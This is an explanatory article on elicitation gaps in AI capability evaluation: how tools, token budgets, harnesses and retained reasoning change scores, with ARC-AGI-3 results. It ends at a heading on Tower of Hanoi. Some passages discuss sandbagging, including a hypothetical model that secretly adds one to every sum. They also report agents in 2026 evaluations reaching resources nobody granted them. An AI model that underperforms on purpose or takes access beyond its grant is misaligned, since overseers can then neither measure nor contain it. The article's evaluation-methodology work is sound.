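# Elicitation gaps in capability evaluation: tools, search and extra reasoning

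## What does a capability evaluation hold fixed?

A capability evaluation is meant to measure what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. Evaluators give the model a set of tasks, decide what it may use and how long it may work, and report a score. The same model can score differently under other conditions. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, supporting software, further training or more computation. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under the tested conditions and its score under the conditions of interest, such as use by a well-funded company or by a criminal with plenty of time.

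*Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, October 2026) shows how a failure can depend on the conditions. It gave ten language models three very large, repetitive jobs. One was to extract product attributes, such as the material, from Amazon listings about 4.77 million times. The model had ten hours and five million tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and the usual unit for counting what a model reads and writes.) Putting each question to the model separately would have far exceeded this budget, so the model had to build a more efficient method, such as a program or a small trained model, and run that on the whole file. In one run, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol noted in its reasoning that it should monitor the budget. It then launched a script that sent thousands of listings, one after another, to a language model for labelling. The tokens ran out soon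 afterwards, and the test software stopped the run.

In this run, the model plainly failed to finish a large job within a fixed budget, even though it could check its remaining tokens at any point and had been told that the run would end when they were gone. The run is much weaker evidence about whether the model can build a good extractor at all. Of the 60 runs in the study, 21 ended at the token limit, and Sonthalia and colleagues repeated those 21 without the cut-off. GPT 5.6 Sol's average score on the listings roughly doubled, from 0.184 to 0.386 out of 1, which is about 90% of what it scored when it handled listings one at a time. On another job, judging how well products matched shoppers' searches, the same model gained only 0.074 and stayed at about half of its one-at-a-time score. The cut-off had hidden a good deal of ability on the listings job and little on the search job, but a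 reader could not have learned this from the original scores.

Not all failures come from limits. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mistook the first 49 lines of a file for the whole file, answered only those, and reported that it had finished with nearly 4.95 million tokens unspent. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long patient-advocacy tasks, most incomplete runs ended because the agent stopped, and only 219 runs reached the limit on actions. A larger budget would probably not help an agent that quits early, though a better prompt might. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts giving up with plenty of tokens left among the easily fixable faults. Runs that do reach a limit also differ in how close they came to finishing. For *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), human reviewers checked 40 failed web-browsing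 runs in which GPT 5.5 had used all 25 of its actions. The model had completed 56% of the task on average and at least 80% in eight runs, but a pass/fail score records all 40 runs as zero because none had finished.

### The parts of a test

A language model is a trained network that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. It cannot open a file or visit a web page by itself. For that it needs a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that runs the model's tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. The model makes a tool call by writing a request in an agreed format, such as a command to run. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model, scaffold and tools together make up a system, and people usually call a system that works through many such steps an agent.

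Scaffolds vary a good deal. METR (2024) built four for its own experiments. The simplest offered a command line and Python, and a later one added file editing, web browsing and image viewing.

A trajectory is one complete run of a model on one task, from first step to stop. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a joint test for AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries. They gave their graders the whole trajectory: the task prompt, every tool call with the reasoning before it and the result after it, and the final output. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many benchmarks can be scored from the end state alone, for example by checking whether the finished program passes its tests.

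Strictly speaking, a score belongs to a system, although announcements usually credit it to the model. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. Its "identity conditions" identify the model by its version, architecture and any fine-tuning (further training for a purpose). Its "operational context" covers the background conditions of the test, including tools, settings and the limit on tokens or queries.

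### What the evaluator sets beforehand

Two evaluations from 2026 illustrate how many settings evaluations now involve. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran models on seven benchmarks at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) to see how scores change with computation. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is a benchmark in which a model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. The table takes its examples from these two evaluations and the studies above.

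| Setting | What the evaluator decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which programs the model can call | Epoch AI: a command line, a text editor and a tool that runs the visible tests |
| Web access | None, filtered or open | Sonthalia and colleagues: open, except for pages that would give away the answers |
| Token budget | The most tokens a run may use | Sonthalia and colleagues: 5 million; Epoch AI: 10 billion |
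| Time limit | When the run must end | Sonthalia and colleagues: 10 hours; Epoch AI: 7 days |
| Attempts | How many separate runs each task gets | McFadyen and colleagues: five per condition; Epoch AI: three |
| Submissions | How many answers the model may hand in during one run | McFadyen and colleagues: up to 999 |
| Feedback | What the model learns after handing in an answer | McFadyen and colleagues: in one condition only that the answer was saved, in the other whether it was correct |
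| Context handling | What happens when the transcript outgrows what the model can read at once | McFadyen and colleagues: past 130,000 tokens, a summary by the model replaces earlier steps |
| Prompt | How the instructions tell the model to work | Seah and colleagues: think step by step and plan before calling a tool |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model may think before each reply | McFadyen and colleagues: high, with up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per reply |

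Evaluators set limits to keep tests affordable and results comparable, and for a long time these limits seemed to make results only slightly less accurate. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that extra budget used to change results rarely, because most models got stuck early and spent the rest without making progress. AISI dates the change, at least for hacking tasks, to models released since November 2025. Some limits now look low for the work involved. Epoch AI notes that many software benchmarks stop at about $1 to $10 of computation even where the task would take a person weeks, whereas a single run on one of its largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. The seven-day limit on Epoch AI's current leaderboard would have cut that run short. Epoch AI warns that leaderboard scores are not directly comparable with those in its paper, which used other limits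 and a different mix of tasks.

The unit of a limit matters as well as its size. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control simulated robots through two interfaces, with the same cap on the number of times the software could call the model. In one, the model requested robot actions through ordinary tool calls, and each call to the model produced 0.65 physical actions on average. In the other, it wrote short programs that each carried out 2.1 actions on average, about three times as many per call to the model. The success rate was 63.1% with tool calls and 71.7% with programs.

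### Notation

Write S(m, O, b) for the score of model m with option set O and budget b. The option set is everything the system may do in a task: its tools, information sources, attempts, feedback and amount of computation. Because evaluators vary the amount of computation so often, it gets a symbol of its own, b, usually counted in tokens. If O₀ and b₀ are the tested conditions and O₁ and b₁ the conditions of interest, then

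elicitation gap = S(m, O₁, b₁) − S(m, O₀, b₀).

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. An evaluator gives the model a command line, one submission and 1 million tokens per task, and the model solves 20. Users can also give it web access, a second submission and 10 million tokens per task, and under those conditions it solves 45, a gap of 25 percentage points. With web access and a second submission but only 1 million tokens, it solves 26. With 10 million tokens but no web access or second submission, it solves 30. These separate gains of 6 and 10 points add up to 16. The other 9 points appear only when both changes are made together, so an evaluator who tested each change alone and added the gains would still underestimate the model. This is what one would expect if reading web pages takes more tokens than the smaller budget allows.

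The gap depends on which users' conditions are of interest. For a user who has the same wider options but only 2 million tokens, it might be 10 points instead of 25. It can also be negative. If an evaluator tells the model whether each answer is correct, which many real users cannot do, the score may overstate what those users would get.

Fine-tuning needs separate treatment because it changes the model itself. A gap that includes it compares m with a retrained version of m, and whoever reports the gap should say so. Each score is also an estimate, so a small measured gap may be due to chance. For example, METR (2024) gained 8 points from better scaffolding on 195 tasks, but the gain was not statistically significant.

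When an evaluator holds m and O fixed and raises b, the scores trace what AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls a capability curve. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the reported score is a lower bound.

### Two meanings of "search"

Papers on elicitation use the word "search" in two senses. In the first, the model uses a tool to query a search engine and read web pages, which gives the system information the model may lack. In the second, the system generates many candidate solutions and chooses among them. This doesn't require outside information, but it uses more computation and requires some way to tell good candidates from bad ones.

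Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) put web search and search over attempts in separate categories in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their tool enhancements include WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to answer factual questions with a web browser. Their solution choice enhancements include a method in which a second model, a verifier, rates 100 candidate answers to a mathematics problem and submits the one it rates highest. A system can use both kinds of search. WebGPT did better when it also chose the best of several answers. METR's most elaborate scaffold of 2024 could browse the web, and at every step it also generated eight possible actions and took the one that a trained scoring model rated highest. The names "web search" and "search over attempts" are safer than "search" alone, because a test that permits one often forbids the other.

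### Origin of the idea, and its use in safety decisions

Davidson and colleagues studied how to forecast AI progress. Earlier forecasting had concentrated on large training runs and paid little attention to what people do with a model afterwards. They sorted these "post-training enhancements" into five groups: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice and better data for fine-tuning. To compare gains on unrelated benchmarks, they estimated how much more training computation a model would have needed to reach the same score without the enhancement. Most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Many people besides the developer could therefore make a released model more capable, so Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which protective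 measures would begin at a capability level below the one considered hazardous.

METR turned this into advice for evaluators in March 2024. Its guidelines recommend a score that represents what a model could do with plausible further enhancement, for three reasons. Someone may steal or modify the model. If many people can use it, some will find prompts and tools that the evaluator never tried. And a developer might have tuned the model to fail the particular test while keeping most of the underlying ability. METR's companion report that month already used the phrase "elicitation gap".

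Later that year Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, wrote of an "evals gap", a broader term for the shortage of good evaluations compared with the decisions that now rest on them. Weak elicitation is only one part of that problem. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, uses Apollo's phrase more narrowly, to mean that models which fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with them. It says that a capability claim that omits the elicitation conditions is therefore "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

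This matters most when a low score is used as evidence of safety. Several AI developers have promised to add safeguards once a model passes a stated level of dangerous ability. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds on 5% of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens and on 30% with 50 million. If the agreed threshold were 20%, the model would fall below it in the first test and exceed it in the second. A success proves that the system can do the task, provided that the model did not cheat or remember the answer, but a failure proves only that it did not do the task under those conditions.

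A developer may still want to use a model's failures as evidence that it is safe to release because it cannot do the harmful thing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out this kind of inability argument and calls for documented elicitation and independent review of the transcripts. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) has a stricter requirement, that elicitation must bring performance close to the system's "ceiling" or the evaluator must know how to extrapolate to it. Both papers also consider sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, for example to avoid being shut down. Sandbagging would be a separate cause of a low score, and more tools or tokens alone would not prevent it.

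How close a test must come to a model's maximum capability depends partly on whom the evaluator is worried about. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of their field and the computation they can pay for. A score that is realistic for an amateur with a small budget may be far too low for a well-funded group, so one evaluation can hardly be right for both unless it reports results under more than one set of conditions.

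## How can the options an evaluator counts differ from those a system has?

An elicitation gap is the difference between a system's scores under two sets of options, so its size is undefined until both sets are specified. A calculator, for instance, might be part of the system under test, an option the evaluator withheld, or something the system could find for itself. Philosophers and AI auditors have proposed accounts of capability that treat these cases differently.

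### What a model can do if it tries

The "conditional analysis" of human abilities, which dates to the early twentieth century, holds that a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin adapt this analysis to language models. They propose that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X were it to "try".

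Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. One correct answer could be luck, so the test needs many vases. Failing in a dim room is weak evidence that Kevin lacks the ability, because he doesn't lose it when the light is poor. Even a perfect record can be misleading, because Kevin may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be sorting worn vases from pristine ones, which happens to give the right answers. According to Harding and Sharadin, AI researchers usually assume that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of conditions. This view accounts for luck and poor light, but it wrongly implies that Kevin has the ability when he has only memorised the answers. The condition about trying is meant to exclude such cases.

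A model "tries" to do X, in the sense used here, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. This doesn't imply will or consciousness. To check whether a model is trying, an evaluator varies the input and sees whether the output changes when, and only when, the variation matters to X. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt had told the model to answer 57 to any question, the answer would still be 57 after 23 was replaced with 24, and the evaluator would discard it as a non-attempt. The evaluator calculates the success rate from the remaining attempts only, and should be wary of drawing any conclusion if few remain.

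Separating attempts from successes helps explain why different kinds of elicitation work. Worked examples in the prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task. Asking the model to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it attempts the task. Safety training mostly affects attempts. A model trained to refuse harmful requests tries them far less often but usually keeps the ability to carry them out, which a suitable prompt can bring out again.

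Harding and Sharadin define the model narrowly, as only the function that takes a list of tokens and scores every possible next token. They treat the prompt, the rule for picking a token from the scores, any content filter and the scaffold as background conditions. The evaluator holds one set of these conditions fixed while varying the questions, then repeats the test with other sets. The model has the ability if it reliably succeeds, when it tries, under at least one set. Fine-tuning makes a new model on this view too, but if a little fine-tuning is enough to produce the ability, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

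This is a generic ability. Evaluators often care more about what a model can do in a specific deployment, in which case they should hold fixed whatever the user cannot change. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website controls the prompt and little else. If the developer adds a content filter that catches every harmful output of some kind, the model keeps its generic ability to produce such output but lacks the ability in that deployment, much as a person who can break a vase can't do so while it is packed in thick bubble wrap.

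The account has difficulty with a case Harding and Sharadin discuss, in which safety training works so well that no prompt could ever get a model to try to write hate speech. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems more natural to say that training has removed the ability. They suggest requiring that there be some action the model could realistically take that would typically lead to X.

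A sandbagging model that secretly adds one to every sum would pass the test for trying, since its answers change with the numbers and not with the wording. An evaluator would record a failed but honest attempt. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone cannot show what an output is directed at, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model. A verdict of "not able" is also less secure than one of "able", because the definition covers every possible set of background conditions and any real test covers only a few.

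### Affordances and three kinds of capability

Auditors need to know what a system could do to the world from where it currently stands. In 2023 Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, set out definitions for this purpose at Apollo Research. They start from the system, which includes the model's weights, its standing prompts and any database it looks things up in. Its affordances are the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that its environment makes available, such as internet access. They then distinguish three kinds of capability:

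- **Absolute capabilities** are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has in its present surroundings.
- **Reachable capabilities** are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with further affordances that it could eventually obtain from there.

In their example, a system such as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, might be unable to add two six-digit numbers, so six-digit addition is not among its contextual capabilities. If it can browse the web, it could use an online calculator to get the right sum, so six-digit addition is among its reachable capabilities. A trained chatbot that is stored but not running has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but this is neither a contextual nor a reachable capability until someone loads it.

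Giving a system more affordances therefore leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged but enlarges the other two kinds. For this reason, Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit before any decision that widens a system's affordances, not only before its first release. Training can do nearly the reverse. A model training on a fixed collection of text can only predict that text, even as its absolute capabilities grow a great deal.

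Generic ability, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, roughly matches absolute capability, and ability in a deployment roughly matches contextual capability. Their account has no counterpart to reachable capability, because the background conditions stay fixed while the model works. That suits a model that answers one question at a time better than it suits an agent, which can install software or find a new source of information halfway through a task.

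An evaluator's list of options can also be wrong if the evaluator confuses what a system is able to use with what it is allowed to use. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish affordances from permissions, which are a system's authorisations to act through its affordances. An agent that has a working internet connection but has been told to stay offline has the affordance without the permission. It may well follow the instruction, but the connection still belongs on any list of what it could use.

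### Does the tool deserve the credit?

Both accounts face the objection that, with unlimited options, almost anything computable counts as a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which picks every token at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is one in 10⁵⁰. Given unlimited attempts and a checker that stops it when the answer appears, it would almost certainly succeed. Tools raise the same problem with far fewer attempts. Any model that can pass a request to a program can use everything that program can do, and "any hypothetical set of affordances" might include a machine that does the whole job at the press of a button.

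The test for trying partly addresses this. A model that merely repeats an answer contained in the prompt fails, because its answer stays the same when the question changes. UNIFORM also fails, because its output doesn't depend on its input. But a system that uses a calculator passes, since its answer changes when 23 becomes 24 and stays the same when only the wording changes. By this test, the system is trying to add and succeeding. That seems right for the system, but it leaves open whether the model itself can add.

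A better reply is to specify the resources available when asking what a model can do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a 2026 paper on how training improves reasoning, defines capability relative to a computational budget. It places a task out of reach when the model's probability of success is practically zero, and within the model's stable capabilities when that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. By this definition, UNIFORM has almost no capabilities at any practical budget. Capability claims can specify tools in the same way. The claim "this system gets at least 90% of six-digit sums right with a web browser and 50,000 tokens" could easily be false, unlike "this system could add, given suitable help."

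An evaluator can partly test how much credit the tool deserves. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, scores a model on a task in three conditions: without help on the smaller tasks that the main one depends on, with correct answers to those smaller tasks, and with false answers to them. An evaluator could treat a calculator similarly. If a system gets 20% of sums right with no calculator, 98% with a working one and 2% with one that returns wrong results, it is evidently copying whatever the calculator shows, and the calculator deserves most of the credit for the 98%. If it still got 20% right with the faulty calculator, it would have to be catching some of the errors. The evaluator could also give the same tool to a very simple script. If a script that just copies the numbers into the calculator also gets 98%, the model has added little.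 On a hacking task, a simple script with the same tools would probably fail, in which case the model deserves much more of the credit.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes a related distinction between latent capabilities, which prompting or adjustments to a model's internal activity can bring out, and absent ones, which require training. A calculator fits neither category, because the model remains as bad at arithmetic as before, but the model and calculator together can now add. Whether to include the calculator in an evaluation depends on the decision being made. Someone comparing two models may want to remove it, while someone assessing a release should usually leave it in, because users will have it, and then ask what those users could already do with the calculator but without the model.

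### Four relations between the two sets

What we can infer about a situation from a score depends on how the options the evaluator counts, O₀, relate to the options the system has in that situation, O₁.

**The evaluator counts fewer options than the system has.** Many evaluations give a model a modest budget and one chance to answer, which McFadyen and colleagues compare to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. They say published results on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult expert questions, usually limit the model to about 64,000 tokens. A paying user can let the model work longer, try again and search the web, so a failure in such a test is weak evidence of what the model could do for that user.

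**The evaluator's set can be wider than the system's.** The AISI study allowed 999 submissions and, in one condition, gave the model oracle feedback (telling it whether each answer was correct). The budget for a simulated attack on a computer network was 100 million tokens. Few users could afford that for a single attempt, and someone with an unsolved research problem has no answer key. But some users have something close to an oracle. A programmer can run tests, and an intruder can see whether a password works.

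Whether a set of options is too wide also depends on who the user is. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. An ordinary customer has fewer options than that, but someone who has stolen the model and can run it without safeguards may have about the same ones. If a model fails a test with such a wide set of options, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than if it fails a narrow test.

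**The two sets may only partly overlap.** The same AISI study gave models no tools on Humanity's Last Exam or HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, but allowed the repeated submissions and, in one condition, the feedback. A doctor using a chatbot has web search but no answer key. We can't tell from the benchmark score alone whether the doctor's results would be better or worse. The evaluator could count only the first answer in the runs without feedback, since everything that went into it is also available to the doctor. Even this is approximate, because a model that can resubmit may give its first answer too early.

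**The system gains options during the run.** An agent that starts with a command line can write a program and then use it, and an agent with a browser can find a calculator. The option set starts as O₀ and grows to include whatever the system can obtain using the options already in it, until nothing new appears or the budget runs out. The system's reachable capabilities depend on the final set. An evaluator can't list that set fully in advance, because its extent depends partly on the abilities the test is supposed to measure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) both reported that agents in 2026 evaluations also reached resources nobody had granted them. A score from such a run does not measure performance under the intended options,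 and evaluators should report it separately.

An evaluator can also miscount a system's options before a run begins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a set from runs that also had access, and one of those transcripts contained the fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

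Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* assigns the prevention of such mistakes to security audits, which aim to stop systems from getting excessive affordances by accident. Deployment audits cover affordances that a developer grants on purpose. For someone reading a score, a written list of options is only a claim about the test. Evaluators need to check that blocked routes really are blocked, and to read the transcripts afterwards for signs that they were not.

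### When a restricted score is a lower bound

If the evaluator's set of options is narrower than the system's, there is a simple argument that the score gives a lower bound. Adding an option that the system can ignore without any loss cannot reduce the best score it could reach, because it could still do what it did before.

To state this more exactly, let V(m, O, b) be the best expected score that model m could reach with option set O and budget b, over all the prompts and working methods that those options allow. S(m, O, b) is the expected score under the method the evaluator actually used. If O₁ contains everything in O₀, and b₁ is at least as large as b₀, then

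S(m, O₀, b₀) ≤ V(m, O₀, b₀) ≤ V(m, O₁, b₁).

The left-hand inequality holds because V takes the best result over a set of methods that includes the evaluator's. The right-hand inequality holds because the system can still use the best restricted method under the wider conditions by not using the new tools or extra tokens.

This argument assumes that one set of options contains the other, so it doesn't apply to sets that only partly overlap or to a test that allowed more options than real use. It also assumes that the task and the marking stay the same, and that the restricted score is sound. A lucky run, a memorised answer or a successful cheat can put the measured score above anything the model could reliably repeat. Finally, it assumes that nobody else reacts to the new option. In a negotiation, for example, a party that gains the power to make further concessions may do worse, because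 the other side now holds out for them.

Ignoring an option must also use no resources, but with language models it often uses some. A model reads its tools' descriptions as part of its input. Forty descriptions of 500 tokens each come to 20,000 tokens. If the evaluator counts all input, as McFadyen and colleagues do, and the model rereads the descriptions at each of 50 steps, they use a million tokens, half of a 2-million-token budget, even if the model never calls a tool. A larger budget can make up for this, but adding the tools while keeping the budget the same may lower even the best attainable score.

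Even if all the assumptions hold, the actual score can fall, because the chain of inequalities ends with V(m, O₁, b₁), the best attainable score, and not with S(m, O₁, b₁), the score the system gets. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks without a browser. With one, it solves 15 new tasks but fails 20 it solved before, because it relies on unreliable pages, so its score drops to 35. The best attainable score has not dropped, because anyone can get back to 40 by removing the browser, and a system that used the browser only when it helped would solve 55. The restricted score of 40 is therefore a lower bound for a careful user who can turn the browser off, but not for someone who leaves it on.

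Extra attempts can similarly lower scores. In their main analysis, McFadyen and colleagues credited a run with the best answer it had submitted so far, so a later mistake could never lower the score. They also rescored the runs without feedback using only the first or the last answer, which is probably closer to ordinary use. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models replaced good answers with worse ones. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, because models that found a correct answer kept it. Longer reasoning can also lower scores on some tasks.

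So an evaluator looking for the most a model can do shouldn't simply switch everything on. Harding and Sharadin recommend testing each model under the background conditions where it does best, even if these differ between models. Searching for those conditions can inflate the result. If an evaluator tries twenty configurations on the same 100 tasks and reports the highest score, some of that score will be luck, so the winning configuration needs another run on fresh tasks.

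## How much do tools, web access and scaffolds change the measured result?

The effect ranges from almost nothing to most of the scale. METR's scaffolding work in 2024 raised the score by 8 points, which may have been due to chance, while in 2026 a change of harness took one model from 62.7% to over 98% on a benchmark of unfamiliar games. The size of the effect depends largely on whether the change removes the main obstacle to the model's success.

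### How a tool changes a task

Without tools, a language model has to carry out a calculation step by step in text. If each step succeeds with probability p and the errors are independent, a calculation of n steps comes out right with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.999, this is 90% for 100 steps, 37% for 1,000 and about 0.0045% for 10,000. With code execution, the model writes a short program and the computer carries out the steps reliably. The model has to get perhaps ten lines of code right, however large n is, and it can test the program on a small case first. The program will still compute the wrong thing if the model has misunderstood the problem.

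Web access helps with missing facts, because a model's built-in knowledge stops at some date and is patchy on obscure subjects. Suppose a model has the necessary facts for 40 of 100 questions, and search supplies them for half of the rest. The model could then answer up to 70 questions, but it would still fail any where it can't reason correctly from the facts.

A scaffold can help with memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and in a long job the transcript outgrows it. The simplest scaffolds then drop the oldest messages. Others use compaction, which replaces earlier messages with a summary, or let the model keep notes in files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a game-playing system that keeps notes this way. Each agent tests its guesses about a game's rules with a few actions at a time,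 then records the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable scripts in files that remain available when the context window fills up.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of memory

The games come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. At each turn the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, written as numbers, and a set of legal actions, but never the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the model needs on each level with the median for people who completed that level.

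OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol initially scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games that ARC Prize uses for verified results and 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes these low scores in large part to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products, one that retains the reasoning and one that compacts long histories. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

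Discarding a model's earlier reasoning can also make its failures harder to explain. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used coding agents to compare the models' recorded reasoning with a winning strategy for each game and find where the models went wrong. Such a comparison can correctly identify a mistake without showing whether the model would have made it with its earlier reasoning in view. When OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol dwell on each action and make little progress, the problem looked like a lack of ability until OpenAI checked what the harness was discarding.

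ARC Prize at first defended its setup, saying that official scores use no provider-specific settings so that comparisons between companies are fair, according to The Decoder. It has since begun to report scores under two conditions, defined in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts longer conversations. Neither gives the model a code interpreter or a web browser.

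ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both conditions at six levels of reasoning effort, with the cost of each run:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
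| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |

The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses the best run from each column, which mixes two effort levels. With both at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. The adapter runs cost less at every effort level, so extra spending can't explain the gap. On games the model solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

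The gap shrinks as reasoning effort increases from low upwards. That fits OpenAI's explanation, since a model that reasons more each turn can rebuild more of what it lost. Oddly, Astra did better on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. This is a guess, but a model without private reasoning may put more of its thinking into the notes, which the harness keeps.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model released in November 2026, scored 70.3% on the Standard harness and 100% with the adapter. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon also improved with the adapter, from 49.8% to 97.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Standard score, 81.2%, which is about 11 points above Astra's on the same minimal interface. A reader who compared Fable's Standard score with Astra's 100% would instead conclude that Fable is about 19 points behind.

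ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter. If so, GPT-6 Astra leads by only 2.3 points. Astra's adapter scores varied by 3.2 points across effort levels, and the highest effort did not give the highest score, so a lead this small is weak evidence that Astra is more capable. The adapter has raised the best models' scores so close to the maximum that the benchmark can hardly distinguish between them.

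The same page can also mislead anyone who uses it to follow progress over time. It shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July, measured with the Standard harness, and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, measured with the adapter. With the Standard harness both times, the score rises from 7.78% to 62.7%. That is still a very large gain for two months, but about 37 points of the apparent jump came from switching to the adapter.

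The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and only lets the model keep using its own earlier thoughts. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two kinds of help in OpenAI's rerun and reached 38.3%, though on the public games. Reaching 99.9% took both a better model and a better harness.

ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should not need more than the Standard harness, and a shared interface makes comparisons between companies cleaner. But the adapter score is a better measure of what Astra can do for a customer, because OpenAI's products retain reasoning and compact long conversations by default.

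### Letting the model write code for the games

Other groups had models play by writing programs. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and what to track. It then writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and uses the program to plan its moves before making them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.33% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings.

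Some of that increase comes from Zeng and colleagues rerunning every game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning effort and keeping the better result, which can raise the average but not lower it. They also reported the score themselves, on games that any harness designer can study in advance. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, similarly claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a verified score of 30.16%, from a run limited to high effort because the testing window was short.

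A harness that suits one game may be useless in another. In its technical report on the benchmark, ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness that let it search files and run commands. The model's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. An average over a few public games could therefore be almost any score, depending on which games the harness's designers had in mind.

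Still, the approach carries over to games the designers have not seen. ARC Prize (2026) gave first place in its mid-year awards to a small open model that treats each game as a coding problem and plays by writing and running Python. Faisal reports that its makers, Tufa Labs, went on to win the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. These entries also changed the models or their training, so we can't tell from them how much writing and running code raised the scores on its own. Frieder, whose system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, credits many complementary choices rather than any single component.

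When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, the model wrote a small code library for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, then added programs to handle combat, track moving patrols and check its predictions against what it observed. ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

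### The dispute over Tower of Hanoi

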